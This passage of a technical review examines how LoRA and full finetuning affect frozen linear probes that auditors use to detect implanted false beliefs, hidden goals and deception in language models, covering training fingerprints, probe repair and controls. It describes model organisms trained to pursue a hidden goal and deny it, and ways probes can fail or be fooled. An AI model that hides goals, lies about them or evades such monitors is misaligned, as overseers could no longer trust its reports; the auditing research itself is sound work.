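A merged adapter can change every entry of a weight matrix, as full finetuning can, but the change still has rank 16. Merged and unmerged adapters are mathematically equivalent, so their near-identical results are expected and don't indicate what full finetuning would do.

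QLoRA appears to damage probes the most, but its training data may explain some of the extra damage. The QLoRA row covers only an adapter trained to refuse unsafe requests, while the LoRA rows average over three kinds of training data. The probe for harmful requests deteriorated mainly after refusal training and barely changed after training on personal information.

Probe degradation depended heavily on the property being probed. Across all twelve updates, the probe for personal information lost at least 0.05 AUROC in 57% of tests, compared with 8% for the probe that separates unsafe requests from ones that only sound unsafe. AUROC also understates the practical damage. For harmful requests, the median AUROC loss was only 0.024, but at a threshold with a 1% false alarm rate, the share of harmful prompts the probe caught fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

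Duan refitted probes in 42 cases and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. So a rank-16 adapter can make a frozen probe unreliable, but a new linear probe can usually still detect the information.

Duan also tried to predict which probes would fail, using only information available before the update. The predictor ranked the drops in probe performance fairly well, even for a type of update it had not been trained on. Its rank correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for a simple table of averages. This test is easier than it sounds, because when Duan held out LoRA, the training data still included merged LoRA, which affects probes in nearly the same way. It's therefore doubtful that the predictor would work for full finetuning.

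### Repairing a probe without new labels

Refitting requires labelled examples, but an auditor who still has the original model can sometimes repair the probe without them. Duan ran the same unlabelled text through both models and fitted a map, *A*, from the new activations to the old ones. The frozen probe is then applied to *Ah* instead of the new activation *h*. Of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and this method repaired all 111 by Duan's fairly lenient standard, which required regaining half of the lost AUROC or ending above 0.70. The actual recovery was better than the standard required. For personal information, the repaired probes reached 0.85 to 0.86, about the same as on the original model. Maps fitted on mismatched pairs of activations made the probes much worse, so the map's flexibility alone doesn't explain the repair.

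With a truth probe, a map like this could hide the belief an auditor is looking for. If the paired text included the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, the map would learn to move the finetuned model's activation for that claim back towards the original model's activation, which the probe classified as false. It would be safer to fit the map on text about other subjects.

The map between the original and finetuned models' activations can involve more than a rotation. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested this mainly on small models trained from scratch on templated stories, using probes that read details such as a character's name or location. As the models continued training, which presumably updated every weight, the accuracy of frozen probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps. A map fitted on about 7,000 pairs of activations restored it in every case. A map that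 could only rotate the activations, keeping all lengths and angles the same, recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Recovering nearly all of it required an additional change of rank 16 to 64 that also stretched or skewed the activations.

That "half" is weak evidence about finetuning, because only one of the three pairs of models in the breakdown compared an earlier and a later version of the same model. The models in each of the other two pairs started from different random weights, so their activations had never been aligned. The ranks are similar to those of common LoRA adapters, but they describe a correction to activations, not a change to weights.

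Dingeto also found a case where finetuning made information harder to detect even with refitted probes. Extra training had made certain words easy to detect with linear probes when they appeared in the input to Pythia-160M, a small language model. After 250 steps of finetuning without that extra objective, the AUROC of refitted probes fell from 0.98 to 0.83. After 2,000 steps it was 0.79, close to the 0.77 of a model that had never had the extra training. Other words remained about as easy to detect as before. Implanted beliefs are also added late in training, so later finetuning might erase them in a similar way, but Dingeto didn't test beliefs.

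### From base models to their successors

Heavier training doesn't always make the original probe work less well. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) fitted probes for harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to two models trained from each. One was the developer's chat model. The other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by finetuning the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger model (distillation).

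Finetuning rotated the direction from the average activation on safe prompts to the average activation on unsafe prompts by 30° to 35° in the distilled models and by 17° to 34° in the chat models. But probes fitted on the original models, which had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93 before finetuning, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 in AUROC when applied to the finetuned models without refitting.

The two-dimensional example suggests why, since a 30° rotation there reduces the AUROC by only 0.03. The real probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a refitted probe achieved on the distilled models, more than the 82% to 86% expected from the angle alone. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was perpendicular to the probe's own direction, where it can't affect the score. Directions unrelated to safety, such as the one separating long prompts from short ones, rotated by similar amounts, so the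 rotation seems to be a general effect of distillation.

Two details make the result less reassuring. The classes were slightly easier to separate in the distilled models than in the base models, which hid some of the loss from reusing the old probes. On the distilled models, refitted probes scored 0.006 to 0.034 higher than frozen ones. The old threshold also transferred less well than the probes' ranking of prompts. On a second set of prompts, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming requests in the base models and 38% to 68% in the distilled ones.

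Tsatsos describes the distillation as supervised finetuning. It was probably full finetuning, since developers usually update all the weights in training on this scale, but that is an assumption. The chat models are less useful for judging the effect of the finetuning method, because their developers combined several kinds of training.

Together with Duan's, these results don't establish that full finetuning degrades frozen probes less than LoRA does, because the two studies mostly probed different properties. The exception is Duan's probe for requests that only sound unsafe, which used XSTest, the same set of prompts that Tsatsos used. In Duan's repair experiments, that probe's median change in AUROC was only −0.001 to −0.010, so frozen probes held up well in both studies on the prompts they share. Even this comparison is imperfect, because Duan's probe started from a median AUROC of 0.99,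 while Tsatsos set a harder test by holding out whole types of prompt.

The difference in properties may therefore explain more than the difference in training. These two studies neither clearly support nor refute the prediction that frozen probes stay more accurate after LoRA. Harmful-trait monitors got worse when Nghiem and colleagues moved them from LoRA to full finetuning, but that test did not include a frozen truth probe.

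### When the answers change more than the activations

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied truth using statements that Marks and Tegmark had collected. Laubrock compared six base models with the versions their developers released after post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant. Refitted probes separated true from false statements at or near the maximum score in every model. The models' own answers were much less consistent. Several base models judged negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" poorly, and post-training corrected this. Post-training can therefore greatly change how a model answers questions about truth while barely changing how well a refitted probe separates true from false statements.

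Laubrock also tested probes from one version of a model on the other. Unlike Tsatsos, who kept the base model's scaling, Laubrock first rescaled each version's activations using that version's own averages and spreads. This removes any uniform shift, so the test measures only whether the probe's direction still works. A probe could pass it and still fail with its old threshold. Laubrock concludes that post-training mainly changed how models turned information into answers, though in several cases it also changed the representation. The released models probably went through full finetuning, but comparing versions doesn't isolate the effect of the finetuning method.

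In a separate experiment, Laubrock used LoRA at rank 16 to train the OLMo 2 7B base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 judgments of whether a human or an AI had written a German news article. The added judgments changed the model's answers considerably, but probe readings taken from the texts themselves changed little. Laubrock included the developer's own finetuned model for reference. That model was trained on about 939,000 conversations, so any difference between the two models could come from the data.

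A frozen probe can also fail when the model hasn't changed. Laubrock fitted probes to detect AI authorship in newspaper articles and applied them to chat messages in the same models. In the Gemma and Qwen models, the probes tended to rank human messages as more AI-like than AI messages. An auditor whose frozen probe fails on a finetuned model should check whether the probe works on the same text in the original model.

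### Truth probes after synthetic documents

The most direct evidence on implanted beliefs comes from Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*. They proposed a variation on SDF called grafting. Researchers usually run SDF on a finished chat model. Nutter and colleagues instead trained a LoRA adapter on the base model, before any chat training, and added the resulting weight change to the chat model:

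$$\theta_{\text{grafted}} = \theta_{\text{chat}} + \Delta_{\text{base}}$$

The idea is to approximate what would have happened if the model had seen the documents before its chat training, without repeating that training.

They implanted four behaviors from AuditBench, a collection of model organisms with hidden behaviors such as promoting themselves or favoring animal welfare. The documents also treat an invented company, Nexus Research, and its AI model, PRISM-4, as real. They could therefore test whether the finetuned model believes that Nexus Research and PRISM-4 exist, and whether it has become more credulous about everything else.

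Nutter and colleagues tested this with about 50 each of real entities (such as Marie Curie), famous fictional ones (Narnia) and made-up ones (Orrenhaus Labs). In the cloze (fill-in) version, the model continues a text such as "Is Narnia real or fictional? It is", and the score is the probability of "real" relative to "fictional". They also trained truth probes on unrelated factual statements and applied them to statements that each entity exists.

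The table shows results before any training to conceal the behavior. "Gap" is the average score for real entities minus the average for made-up ones, in percentage points. The last column gives the AUROC for telling real entities from made-up ones, using a probe fitted on the original chat model and then frozen.

| Model | Invented targets rated real (cloze) | Gap (cloze) | Gap (truth probe) | Frozen probe, AUROC |
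|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, original | 25.1% | 87.4 | 30.0 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-14B, usual SDF | 95.1% | 31.4 | 9.7 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-14B, grafted | 98.1% | 69.7 | 18.6 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, original | 38.5% | 78.0 | 28.6 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, usual SDF | 94.8% | 22.6 | 11.1 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, grafted | 97.8% | 66.1 | 20.7 | 0.83 |

In Qwen, usual SDF badly weakened the frozen truth probe. In Llama, the same kind of training barely affected the probe's AUROC, but it narrowed the average gap in probe scores a lot and made the model's own answers even less discriminating than Qwen's. An auditor who checked only the frozen probe's AUROC would have concluded that the Llama model was almost undamaged.

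Both the usual and the grafted versions used LoRA on the same documents. In Qwen, changing only the model the adapter was trained on changed the frozen probe's AUROC by 0.10. A comparison between LoRA and full finetuning would need to start both from the same version of the model, because otherwise this effect could easily look like an effect of the method.

Grafting may also look better partly because it implants beliefs and behaviors less strongly. In Llama, the grafted models scored 42.5 out of 100 for showing the trained behavior, compared with 74.6 after usual SDF. Nutter and colleagues tested this separately with five false facts in Qwen, stopping usual SDF when belief in the facts was about as strong as in the grafted model (84% and 82%). The cloze gap was still larger with grafting (80.5 points, compared with 60.3 with usual SDF), so weaker implantation doesn't explain the whole advantage.

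### A weaker sense of what is real

The cloze answers show that the damage can extend to subjects unrelated to the training documents. After usual SDF, Qwen's probability that the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, is real rose from 3% to 53%. For Harry Potter, it rose from 1% to 55%.

These percentages compare only two possible next words, which together often made up less than 5% of the model's predicted probability. Nutter and colleagues therefore also sampled complete replies and had another model judge them. The gaps between real and invented entities were wider by this measure, but grafted models still distinguished the two better than models trained with standard SDF.

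The problem also occurs with full-weight updates. In another experiment, Nutter and colleagues trained every weight of the Qwen base model on documents about animal welfare mixed with ordinary web text. When they added the resulting weight changes to a chat model, the probe gave made-up entities an average 50% chance of being real, compared with 61% after SDF on the chat model itself. When chat training came after the documents, the average was only 5 points higher than for a model that had not been trained on the documents. The chat training in this experiment was much lighter than a commercial developer's, so these percentages can't be compared with the LoRA results to rank the methods.

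Sutradhar and Roger later ran a version of the cloze test on Qwen3-8B, with 24 real entities and matching sets of famous fictional and invented ones. Models trained by ordinary SDF on a single false fact lost much of their ability to distinguish real entities from invented ones. The prompt-conditioned model, which learned from documents about many facts, kept most of that ability. Sutradhar and Roger trained it with a rank-64 adapter, so low-rank training can implant a tendency to accept false facts without this much damage. Its training data also included true facts and ordinary instructions with the original model's answers, which may have helped. All the models scored about the same as the original on three standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so such tests wouldn't have revealed the problem.

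Some published SDF models may also be less affected than these. When Nutter and colleagues put a fixed marker before each document, as Slocum and colleagues did, the average rating for made-up entities after usual SDF fell from 59% to 28%. The marker also weakened the trained behavior.

### How a frozen probe could overstate a belief

If finetuning makes a model more credulous in general, an auditor who tests only the implanted claim will attribute the whole change to that claim. After usual SDF, Qwen rated the invented targets in its training documents 95% likely to be real. Its rating for the fictional Tyrell Corporation also rose, so part of the increase for the targets would probably have happened for any invented company.

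The truth probe shows a different pattern from the cloze answers. In Qwen, its average score rose only from 45% to 50% for made-up entities but fell from 76% to 60% for real ones. The drop for real entities could be the main source of error in the implanted belief rate, because that rate also depends on the probe classifying the correct claim as false.

Suppose an auditor tests a pair of claims that training never touched, and the general damage changes a frozen probe's scores by the same amounts as in Qwen:

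| Claim | Before | After | Classified as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible false claim | 0.47 | 0.52 | True |
| Correct but obscure claim | 0.62 | 0.46 | False |

The pair now counts as an implanted belief, though the model learned nothing about it. If a clear-cut pair had started at 0.05 and 0.95, the same changes would have moved it to 0.10 and 0.79, and the probe would still have classified both correctly. This error is most likely for plausible or obscure claims, which SDF also implants most easily.

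Running the frozen probe on similar pairs absent from the training documents would show how often this happens. If 20% of those pairs also switched, an implanted belief rate of 60% would be much less impressive. Refitting the probe on ordinary facts also helps, because it moves the threshold to where true and false statements now divide. But refitting can't restore a distinction that has weakened in the model itself. In the experiments on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the gap between ordinary true and false statements stayed narrower even for refitted probes.

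## Is the probe reading the belief or a mark of the training run?

Finetuning changes a model's activations in ways unrelated to what the model now believes. A training fingerprint is a change that shows a particular training run took place, regardless of what the model learned. Probes pick up fingerprints easily, so a probe that seems to detect a belief may partly be detecting the training. LoRA and full finetuning both leave fingerprints, and a difference between those fingerprints could be mistaken for a difference in belief.

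### How a fingerprint affects a probe

Suppose finetuning changes the activation for a statement from *h* to

$$h' = h + c_{\text{belief}} + c_{\text{mark}}$$

where the first added vector comes from a change in belief and the second is the fingerprint. Real training doesn't divide so neatly, but the formula shows the problem. The score of a probe with direction *w* changes by *w*·*c*(belief) + *w*·*c*(mark), and the researcher sees only the sum.

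Whether a probe learns to use the fingerprint depends on the examples it is trained to separate. If a researcher trains one model to be honest and another to be dishonest, then fits a probe to tell their activations apart, every activation carries the fingerprint of the model it came from, so the probe can succeed without detecting honesty.

An adversarial probe compares statements within a single model, so it can't use a mark that appears on all text. But a mark that appears only on claims from the training documents would let it separate implanted facts from genuine knowledge.

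An ordinary truth probe refitted on facts that the finetuning never mentioned can't learn either kind of mark if it appears equally in true and false statements. But the mark on the implanted claim can still change the probe's score for that claim if it points partly along the probe's direction, *w*.

Prompting can cause a similar confusion. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), the probes detected whether a model had deceptive instructions, not whether it went on to deceive.

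### Telling apart two models trained on random data

In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) measured a mark of the training run in five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters. The main experiment used LoRA to make two versions of each model. One learned correct answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and the other learned plausible wrong answers. In four of the models, a linear probe separated the two versions' activations with an AUROC of 1.000 within the first three layers. In the smallest model, Pythia-1.4B, the AUROC reached 0.9997 at layer 23.

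The same test on the original models already gave an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.84. A model computes the same activations each time it processes the same text, so this part of the separation must come from differences between the correct and incorrect answers.

The rest could come from what the two versions had learned, or just from their different training runs. To find out, Zolfaghari trained two control versions of each model on random subsets of data unrelated to the difference between honest and dishonest answers. A probe distinguished the two controls with an AUROC of about 0.99 to 1.00 from layer 1 onwards in all five models.

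A nearly perfect probe result after one layer is unlikely to depend on what the model believes, because by then the model has barely begun to combine the words of a sentence.

The difference can also be tiny. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average activations of the honest and dishonest versions at layer 1 were about 0.05 apart, while a typical activation there had a length of about 31. A probe can detect a difference this small if sentences vary even less in the same direction. Adding strong random noise to the dishonest version's activations lowered the AUROC to 0.61 in that model's early layers, but left it at 1.0 in the late ones.

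Zolfaghari calls the effect a LoRA fingerprint, which is slightly misleading because both control versions used LoRA, and the probe detected which training run a model came from. The study didn't include fully finetuned models, but two such models would also have different weights, so a probe could probably tell them apart too.

### Duplicates on both sides of the split

The first results of the control test were so close to perfect that Zolfaghari suspected an error, and found one in the cross-validation. Cross-validation splits the examples into several parts, often five, and tests the probe on each part after training it on the others. The score is fair only if the probe wasn't trained on any of the examples used to test it.

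Zolfaghari averaged the activations over all the tokens in each text, and short or formulaic answers sometimes produced identical or nearly identical averages. When one copy was in the training data and another in the test data, the probe could classify the test copy because it had memorized the training copy.

Suppose a dataset has 100 random vectors, each appearing twice with the same arbitrary label, so there is no pattern to learn. With thousands of dimensions, a linear probe can memorize every training example. In five-fold cross-validation, about 80% of test vectors have a duplicate in the training data, and the probe classifies those correctly. It guesses on the other 20% and gets about half of them right, so its expected accuracy is about 90%.

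A grouped split solves this problem by keeping all copies of a vector in the same part. With this split, Zolfaghari still found an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, so duplicates don't explain the fingerprint.

Randomly shuffling the labels, a common check for such errors, can miss this one. If the researcher shuffles the labels one example at a time, twins often end up with different labels, so memorizing one no longer helps the probe classify the other. The probe in the example would then score about 50%, and the procedure would look sound. Shuffling the labels of whole groups would expose the problem.

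### Does the honesty probe use the fingerprint?

Zolfaghari compared the direction that separates the two control versions with the one that separates the honest and dishonest versions. Their average absolute cosine similarity ranged from 0.016 to 0.048 across models. In Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.038, about three times what two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would give, but still very small.

Removing the fingerprint direction from the activations increased the honesty probe's log-loss, a measure of error that accounts for the probe's confidence, by 4% to 23%. The absolute increase may be small, because a probe with an AUROC of 1.000 can have almost no log-loss to begin with. For example, an increase from 0.010 to 0.012 would be 20%. Zolfaghari concludes that the two signals are largely but not completely separate.

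That conclusion is weaker than it looks. Anything that all LoRA runs have in common cancels out when one control version's activations are subtracted from the other's. The fingerprint that remains is specific to those two runs:

$$d_{\text{control}} = m_A - m_B, \qquad d_{\text{honesty}} = (b_H - b_D) + (m_H - m_D)$$

Here *m* is the mark each run leaves and *b* is the effect of learning honest or dishonest answers. If the marks are unrelated to each other, the two directions will be nearly perpendicular even when *b*_H and *b*_D are equal and the honesty probe detects only marks.

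A stronger test would be to train several honest and several dishonest versions of the model, fit the probe on some of them, and test it on versions from other training runs. A mark specific to one run couldn't help the probe classify those versions. Zolfaghari trained Gemma-2-2B with three random seeds but reports a separate probe for each seed.

Another result may point to run-specific marks. In four of the models, the honesty probes transferred from TruthfulQA to exam questions on other subjects with an AUROC above 0.99, but reached only 0.52 to 0.59 on reworded TruthfulQA questions. Zolfaghari takes this to mean that the direction depends on the wording of the questions, but the exam questions were worded differently too. The adapters for the rewording test may have had different settings, because the original computing environment had been lost. A probe that had learned the marks of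 the old runs would fail in this way if it were tested on activations from new ones.

The study is a preprint by a single author, and the LoRA rank and learning rate vary between models. The fingerprint results for the three Gemma seeds are identical to four decimal places, so they should count as one result. The finding that a probe can distinguish two training runs is still credible, because the probe needs only a small, consistent difference and the result appeared in every model.

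### Activations that encode when a model learned something

A fingerprint can also mark only some statements within a model. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, tested whether activations encode how recently a model learned about something. They took questions and answers about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random string so that the model couldn't use what it already knew. They divided the people into six groups and finetuned all the weights of Llama-3.2-1B on one group after another.

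They then asked a kind of question that hadn't appeared in training, such as what one of the strings means, and recorded the activations. A linear probe, tested on people who weren't in its training data, distinguished the first group from the last with over 90% accuracy. The average activations of the six groups also lay in order along a line.

When Krasheninnikov and colleagues retrained the model on an earlier group, that group moved to the most recent end of the line, so a group's position doesn't depend only on when the model was first trained on it. Training on a group for 15 passes instead of 5 also moved it further towards that end.

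After 30 more passes through all six groups mixed together, the probe was still about 63% accurate. Its accuracy was 50% when the model had learned everything in mixed order from the start, which confirms that the order of training produced the signal. Matching the two groups on the size and spread of their activations, or on the model's confidence, mostly didn't remove the signal.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues found the same effect with LoRA, with a probe accuracy of about 85%. The LoRA experiment used a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, with a rank of 128 and a learning rate four times as high, so that accuracy isn't evidence that LoRA leaves a weaker mark.

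Implanted beliefs are the last thing a model learns, so a probe that seems to detect that they are false could be detecting that they are recent. This risk may be smaller for claims about familiar subjects. In an experiment where every person appeared in two training stages, with different questions in each, a probe could identify which stage had contained a particular question only about 60% of the time. The model had mainly encoded how recently it was trained on the person, rather than on the individual fact. A new claim about cakes may therefore be harder to identify as recent than one about an invented company, because the model already learned about cakes in pretraining.

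### Controls for a belief probe

The most direct control for a mark like this is to implant true facts alongside false ones, as Slocum and colleagues did. Suppose a probe detects only whether a claim was in the training documents, and labels those claims false and all others true. For a false implanted fact, it labels both the implanted claim and the correct one accurately. For a fact that training never mentioned, it labels both the true and false versions true, so only one label is right. With 20 facts of each kind, its accuracy is 75%.

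If the dataset also includes 20 implanted true facts, the probe wrongly labels each one false and its untrained opposite true, so its accuracy falls to 50%. A probe fitted to this larger dataset therefore gains no accuracy from using the mark.

Other controls deal with different problems, and each leaves something open.

| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Implanted true facts | A mark on every claim in the training documents | A mark on false claims only, such as a more surprised tone in their documents |
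| Finetunes on unrelated data, with the same method and settings | A general effect of finetuning on the probe's scores | A mark tied to the topic of the belief |
| Held-out topics | Memorized details of particular facts | A mark that all implanted facts share |
| Shuffled labels | A test that gives high scores when there is nothing to learn | Any real difference other than belief |
| Grouped splits | Copies or close variants in both training and test data | A mark shared across groups |
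| Several runs for each condition | A mark specific to one run | A mark that every run in the condition shares |

Good results on held-out topics can be particularly misleading. They usually suggest that a probe has found something general, but a fingerprint of training can also generalize to new topics. Recency was detectable for people the probe had never seen, and the mark of a whole run can appear on any text.

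### Changing the belief without changing the weights

Another way to hold the fingerprint constant is to use one set of weights for a model that has the belief only in some contexts. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, did this with a hidden goal. They used LoRA to train a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to steer enterprise customers towards renting computing power from Bird Labs, a fictional company, and to deny having this goal. The system prompt stated which kind of customer the model was serving, and with free-tier users it behaved like the original model.

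The probe, a small transformer, had learned to detect false statements in unrelated conversations. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared its scores for the model's denials of this goal with its scores for honest denials of goals the model didn't have. In the enterprise setting, the AUROC was 0.997, and the probe flagged 94% of the false denials at a false alarm rate of 2%. In the free-tier setting, it flagged 2% of the denials about Bird Labs, no more than the false alarm rate.

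The weights were the same in both settings, so a mark on the whole model can't explain the difference. But the AUROC in the free-tier setting was still 0.75, so the probe tended to rate denials about Bird Labs as more suspicious there too. Training on the topic might have left a mark, or some of the hidden goal might carry over into that setting. This result concerns lying about a goal. Running the same test on implanted facts would require a model that accepts a false claim only in certain contexts.

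The probes also did fairly well on most of the seven organisms that Cooney and colleagues had trained, on which earlier activation detectors had done poorly. Across all eight organisms, which all used LoRA, the probe had a median AUROC of 0.908. The model's own probabilities for answering "yes" or "no" to a question about its honesty did about as well, with a median of 0.913.

### When LoRA and full finetuning leave different marks

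The two methods could leave different marks because LoRA can add new singular directions to the weights, the methods use different learning rates, and one may need more passes through the documents than the other.

Suppose the first coordinate of an activation represents truth and the second marks recently trained claims. True claims lie around (2, 0). The two finetuning methods implant a false claim equally well, but LoRA leaves a stronger mark. Each group has a standard deviation of 1 along the second coordinate.

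| | LoRA | Full finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Implanted false claims | (2, 3) | (2, 1) |
| Implanted true claims | (2, 3) | (2, 1) |
| AUROC, implanted false claims against genuine truths | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| AUROC, implanted false claims against implanted true ones | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The implanted claims have the same position on the truth coordinate with both finetuning methods. The first AUROC, taken alone, would suggest that full finetuning had planted the belief more deeply, because the probe separates it less well from genuine knowledge. Comparing these claims with true claims implanted in the same run removes the effect of the mark, and the apparent difference disappears.

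An ordinary truth probe can produce the opposite error. Suppose the cake claim scores −2 before σ is applied, and a real change in belief raises this score by 1.5 under both methods. If the mark from full finetuning also adds 1 along the probe's direction, while the mark from LoRA adds nothing, the final scores are 0.5 and −0.5. The probe classifies the claim as true after full finetuning and false after LoRA, although the change in belief was the same. True facts implanted in the same runs would help reveal this error, because their scores would also rise by an extra 1 after full finetuning.

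## How much depends on the data and the amount of training instead?

The training documents, any ordinary text mixed in with them, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data can matter more than the choice between LoRA and full finetuning. In the direct comparison on false facts, full finetuning left slightly stronger traces of the training topic than LoRA did, but adding one web page for every ten training documents removed much of the trace.

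### Mixing in ordinary text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tested this mixing with three false facts in Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. The researchers always used 40,000 synthetic documents and added between 4,000 and 80,000 samples of web text, for ratios from 1:0.1 to 1:2. As before, they decoded the average activation difference on unrelated text and steered the models with it.

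The traces weakened clearly at the lowest ratio. At 1:1, the agent trying to guess the training goal never averaged more than 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying only the topic. At 1:2, steered answers were close to the baseline in all three models, though Qwen's still contained a few relevant words.

The models saw the same number of synthetic documents at every ratio, so less training on the false fact doesn't explain the weaker traces. But the web text made the fact harder to learn in some cases. In Llama, the trace fell to the baseline at 1:0.1, and the model's behavioral score for accepting the false fact also fell, though less completely. The other two models lost much less of the belief. Llama's weak trace could therefore be partly due to the model learning the fact less well.

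The researchers think the trace is a form of overfitting, because undoing the shift made the models worse at predicting their training documents, as described earlier. If δ is the average activation difference, the test replaces each finetuned activation with

$$\tilde h = P\,h_{\text{original}} + (I-P)\,h_{\text{finetuned}}, \qquad P = \frac{\delta\delta^\top}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}$$

where *P* keeps only the part of a vector that lies along δ. For example, if δ points along the first coordinate, the original activation is (1, 2) and the finetuned one is (4, 3), the result is (1, 3).

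Resetting any direction might do some damage, so the researchers also reset 64 comparison directions, each the difference between the original model's activations at two random positions in chat text. They didn't use random vectors because the model might barely use those directions, which would make the test too easy. Resetting the comparison directions had an average effect close to zero, except in Gemma. In models trained with web text, undoing the shift did less damage to predictions of the training documents, which fits the overfitting explanation.

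A rough calculation suggests how web text has this effect. Suppose the model can only add the same shift, of size *s*, to all text. The shift changes the prediction error by −*gs* + ½*ks*² on the synthetic documents, where *g* measures how much it helps and *k* how costly it is, and by ½*ks*² on web text. If synthetic documents make up a share *p* of the training data, the average error is lowest at

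$$s = \frac{pg}{k}$$

At a ratio of 1:0.1, *p* is 0.91, so the best shift is only 9% smaller than without web text. That difference is much too small to explain the results, especially since the decoding and steering methods rescale the shift. The models probably learned to distinguish the two kinds of text and to shift only on the synthetic documents. A few thousand web pages might be enough to teach them this.

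Even a rank-1 LoRA could learn such a conditional shift, because if the direction it responds to is active only on the synthetic documents, the adapter adds almost nothing to the model's activations on web text. Both finetuning methods should therefore be able to respond to mixing, though not necessarily equally.

### Narrow and broad training

If a narrow dataset causes the trace, broad training should leave little trace. The same researchers examined ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, and found minimal or no detectable traces. In vision-language models adapted to a particular domain, the traces were weaker than those from narrow datasets but still partly detectable.

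Developers usually update every weight during chat training, so this is some evidence that full finetuning alone doesn't produce a readable trace. The result also limits what an auditor can conclude from narrowly trained model organisms. A method that detects a belief about baking implanted with 40,000 documents about cakes might miss a false belief that a model picked up from a few pages in a large, varied dataset, whichever finetuning method the developer used.

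Changing the training procedure reduced the traces less than changing the data did. The researchers tried suppressing chosen concepts in the model's activations during finetuning, but this had little effect.

### Making a belief more or less salient

A model can hold a false belief without bringing it up all the time. Researchers use "salience" to mean how readily an implanted fact appears when nobody has asked about it. Slocum and colleagues wanted low salience, so they used the document marker and web text described earlier.

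The marker makes it easy for the model to tell the documents apart from other text, so it can learn to predict text about baking after the marker and treat unmarked text normally. An auditor's test sentences don't contain the marker, so any general shift towards baking that depends on it won't appear in the model's activations on those sentences. Ideally the model still answers 450°F when someone asks about cakes. In practice the general shift can be hard to separate from the implanted belief. Nutter and colleagues found that a marker reduced a model's general credulity but also weakened the behavior they were trying to implant.

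Researchers sometimes want high salience, for example to test whether a model acts on a fact during a task that never mentions it. They can leave out the marker and the web text, write documents that resemble the task, or train on the same documents several times. These changes would probably make the topic easier to find in activation differences. It's less clear that they would raise a truth probe's score for the claim, because a model can mention a fact more often without representing it as more true.

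Slocum and colleagues concluded that the diversity of SDF's documents was a major reason why the implanted beliefs carried over to indirectly related questions, after comparing SDF with finetuning on paraphrases of a single description of the false world. SDF was also as effective or more effective in larger models. So if one laboratory used LoRA on varied documents in a large model and another used full finetuning on paraphrases in a small one, a difference in their probe results would be very weak evidence about the effect of the finetuning method.

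### Rank and the number of passes

The rank of an adapter and the length of training can partly substitute for each other. Slocum and colleagues found that a rank-1 adapter implanted beliefs much less well than a rank-64 adapter after one pass through the documents, but recovered after ten passes. They measured this with behavioral tests, so it isn't known whether the probe readings also recovered.

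Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that extra passes over the data during full finetuning strengthened the signal of recent training in the model's activations. If the same is true of LoRA, a rank-1 model trained for ten passes could match a rank-64 model's answers and still be easier for an adversarial probe to detect.

*LogitTrace*, by He, Zhao and colleagues, varied the rank and used a model's activations to detect test problems that the model had memorized from its training data. At each layer, the detector applies the model's output matrix to the activation at the start of the answer. It records the probability of each digit from 0 to 9, how concentrated those probabilities are, and how they change from one layer to the next. A small neural network then classifies the problem as memorized or new. The models tended to settle on an answer in earlier layers when they had memorized the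 problem.

He et al. trained the detector once and kept it fixed. They finetuned Llama-3.1-8B for 32 passes over a set of problems at each of seven ranks and applied the detector to the same problems.

| LoRA rank | Problems the model could complete word for word | Problems the detector flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No finetuning | 17.8% | 2.2% |
| 8 | 27.2% | 14.9% |
| 16 | 41.8% | 19.0% |
| 32 | 52.2% | 29.7% |
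| 64 | 58.9% | 38.0% |
| 128 | 69.8% | 39.9% |
| 256 | 75.9% | 44.3% |
| 512 | 78.5% | 45.1% |

The detection rate and the amount the model had memorized both rose with each increase in rank, so the table can't show whether a rank-8 model and a rank-512 model that had memorized equally many problems would have different detection rates. Even at rank 512, the detector flagged fewer than half of the problems, although the model could complete more than three-quarters of them.

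The training settings also favored high ranks. He and colleagues used the same learning rate throughout and set the scaling constant α to twice the rank. In LoRA, α/*r* multiplies the contribution of each of the *r* components. With the kind of optimizer they used, every weight in the adapter moves by a similar amount in the first steps, so the early improvement is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{\alpha}{r}\times r\times\eta = \alpha\eta$$

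where η is the learning rate. When α is 2*r*, a rank-512 adapter therefore starts learning about 64 times as fast as a rank-8 adapter. The gap won't stay that large, but some of the apparent effect of rank may come from faster training.

The detection rates show that a detector can appear to work better at higher ranks just because the models have learned more. They are weak evidence about truth probes, since memorizing the wording of a test problem is different from accepting a false claim. The experiment also didn't include full finetuning.

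### Different training methods with the same behavior

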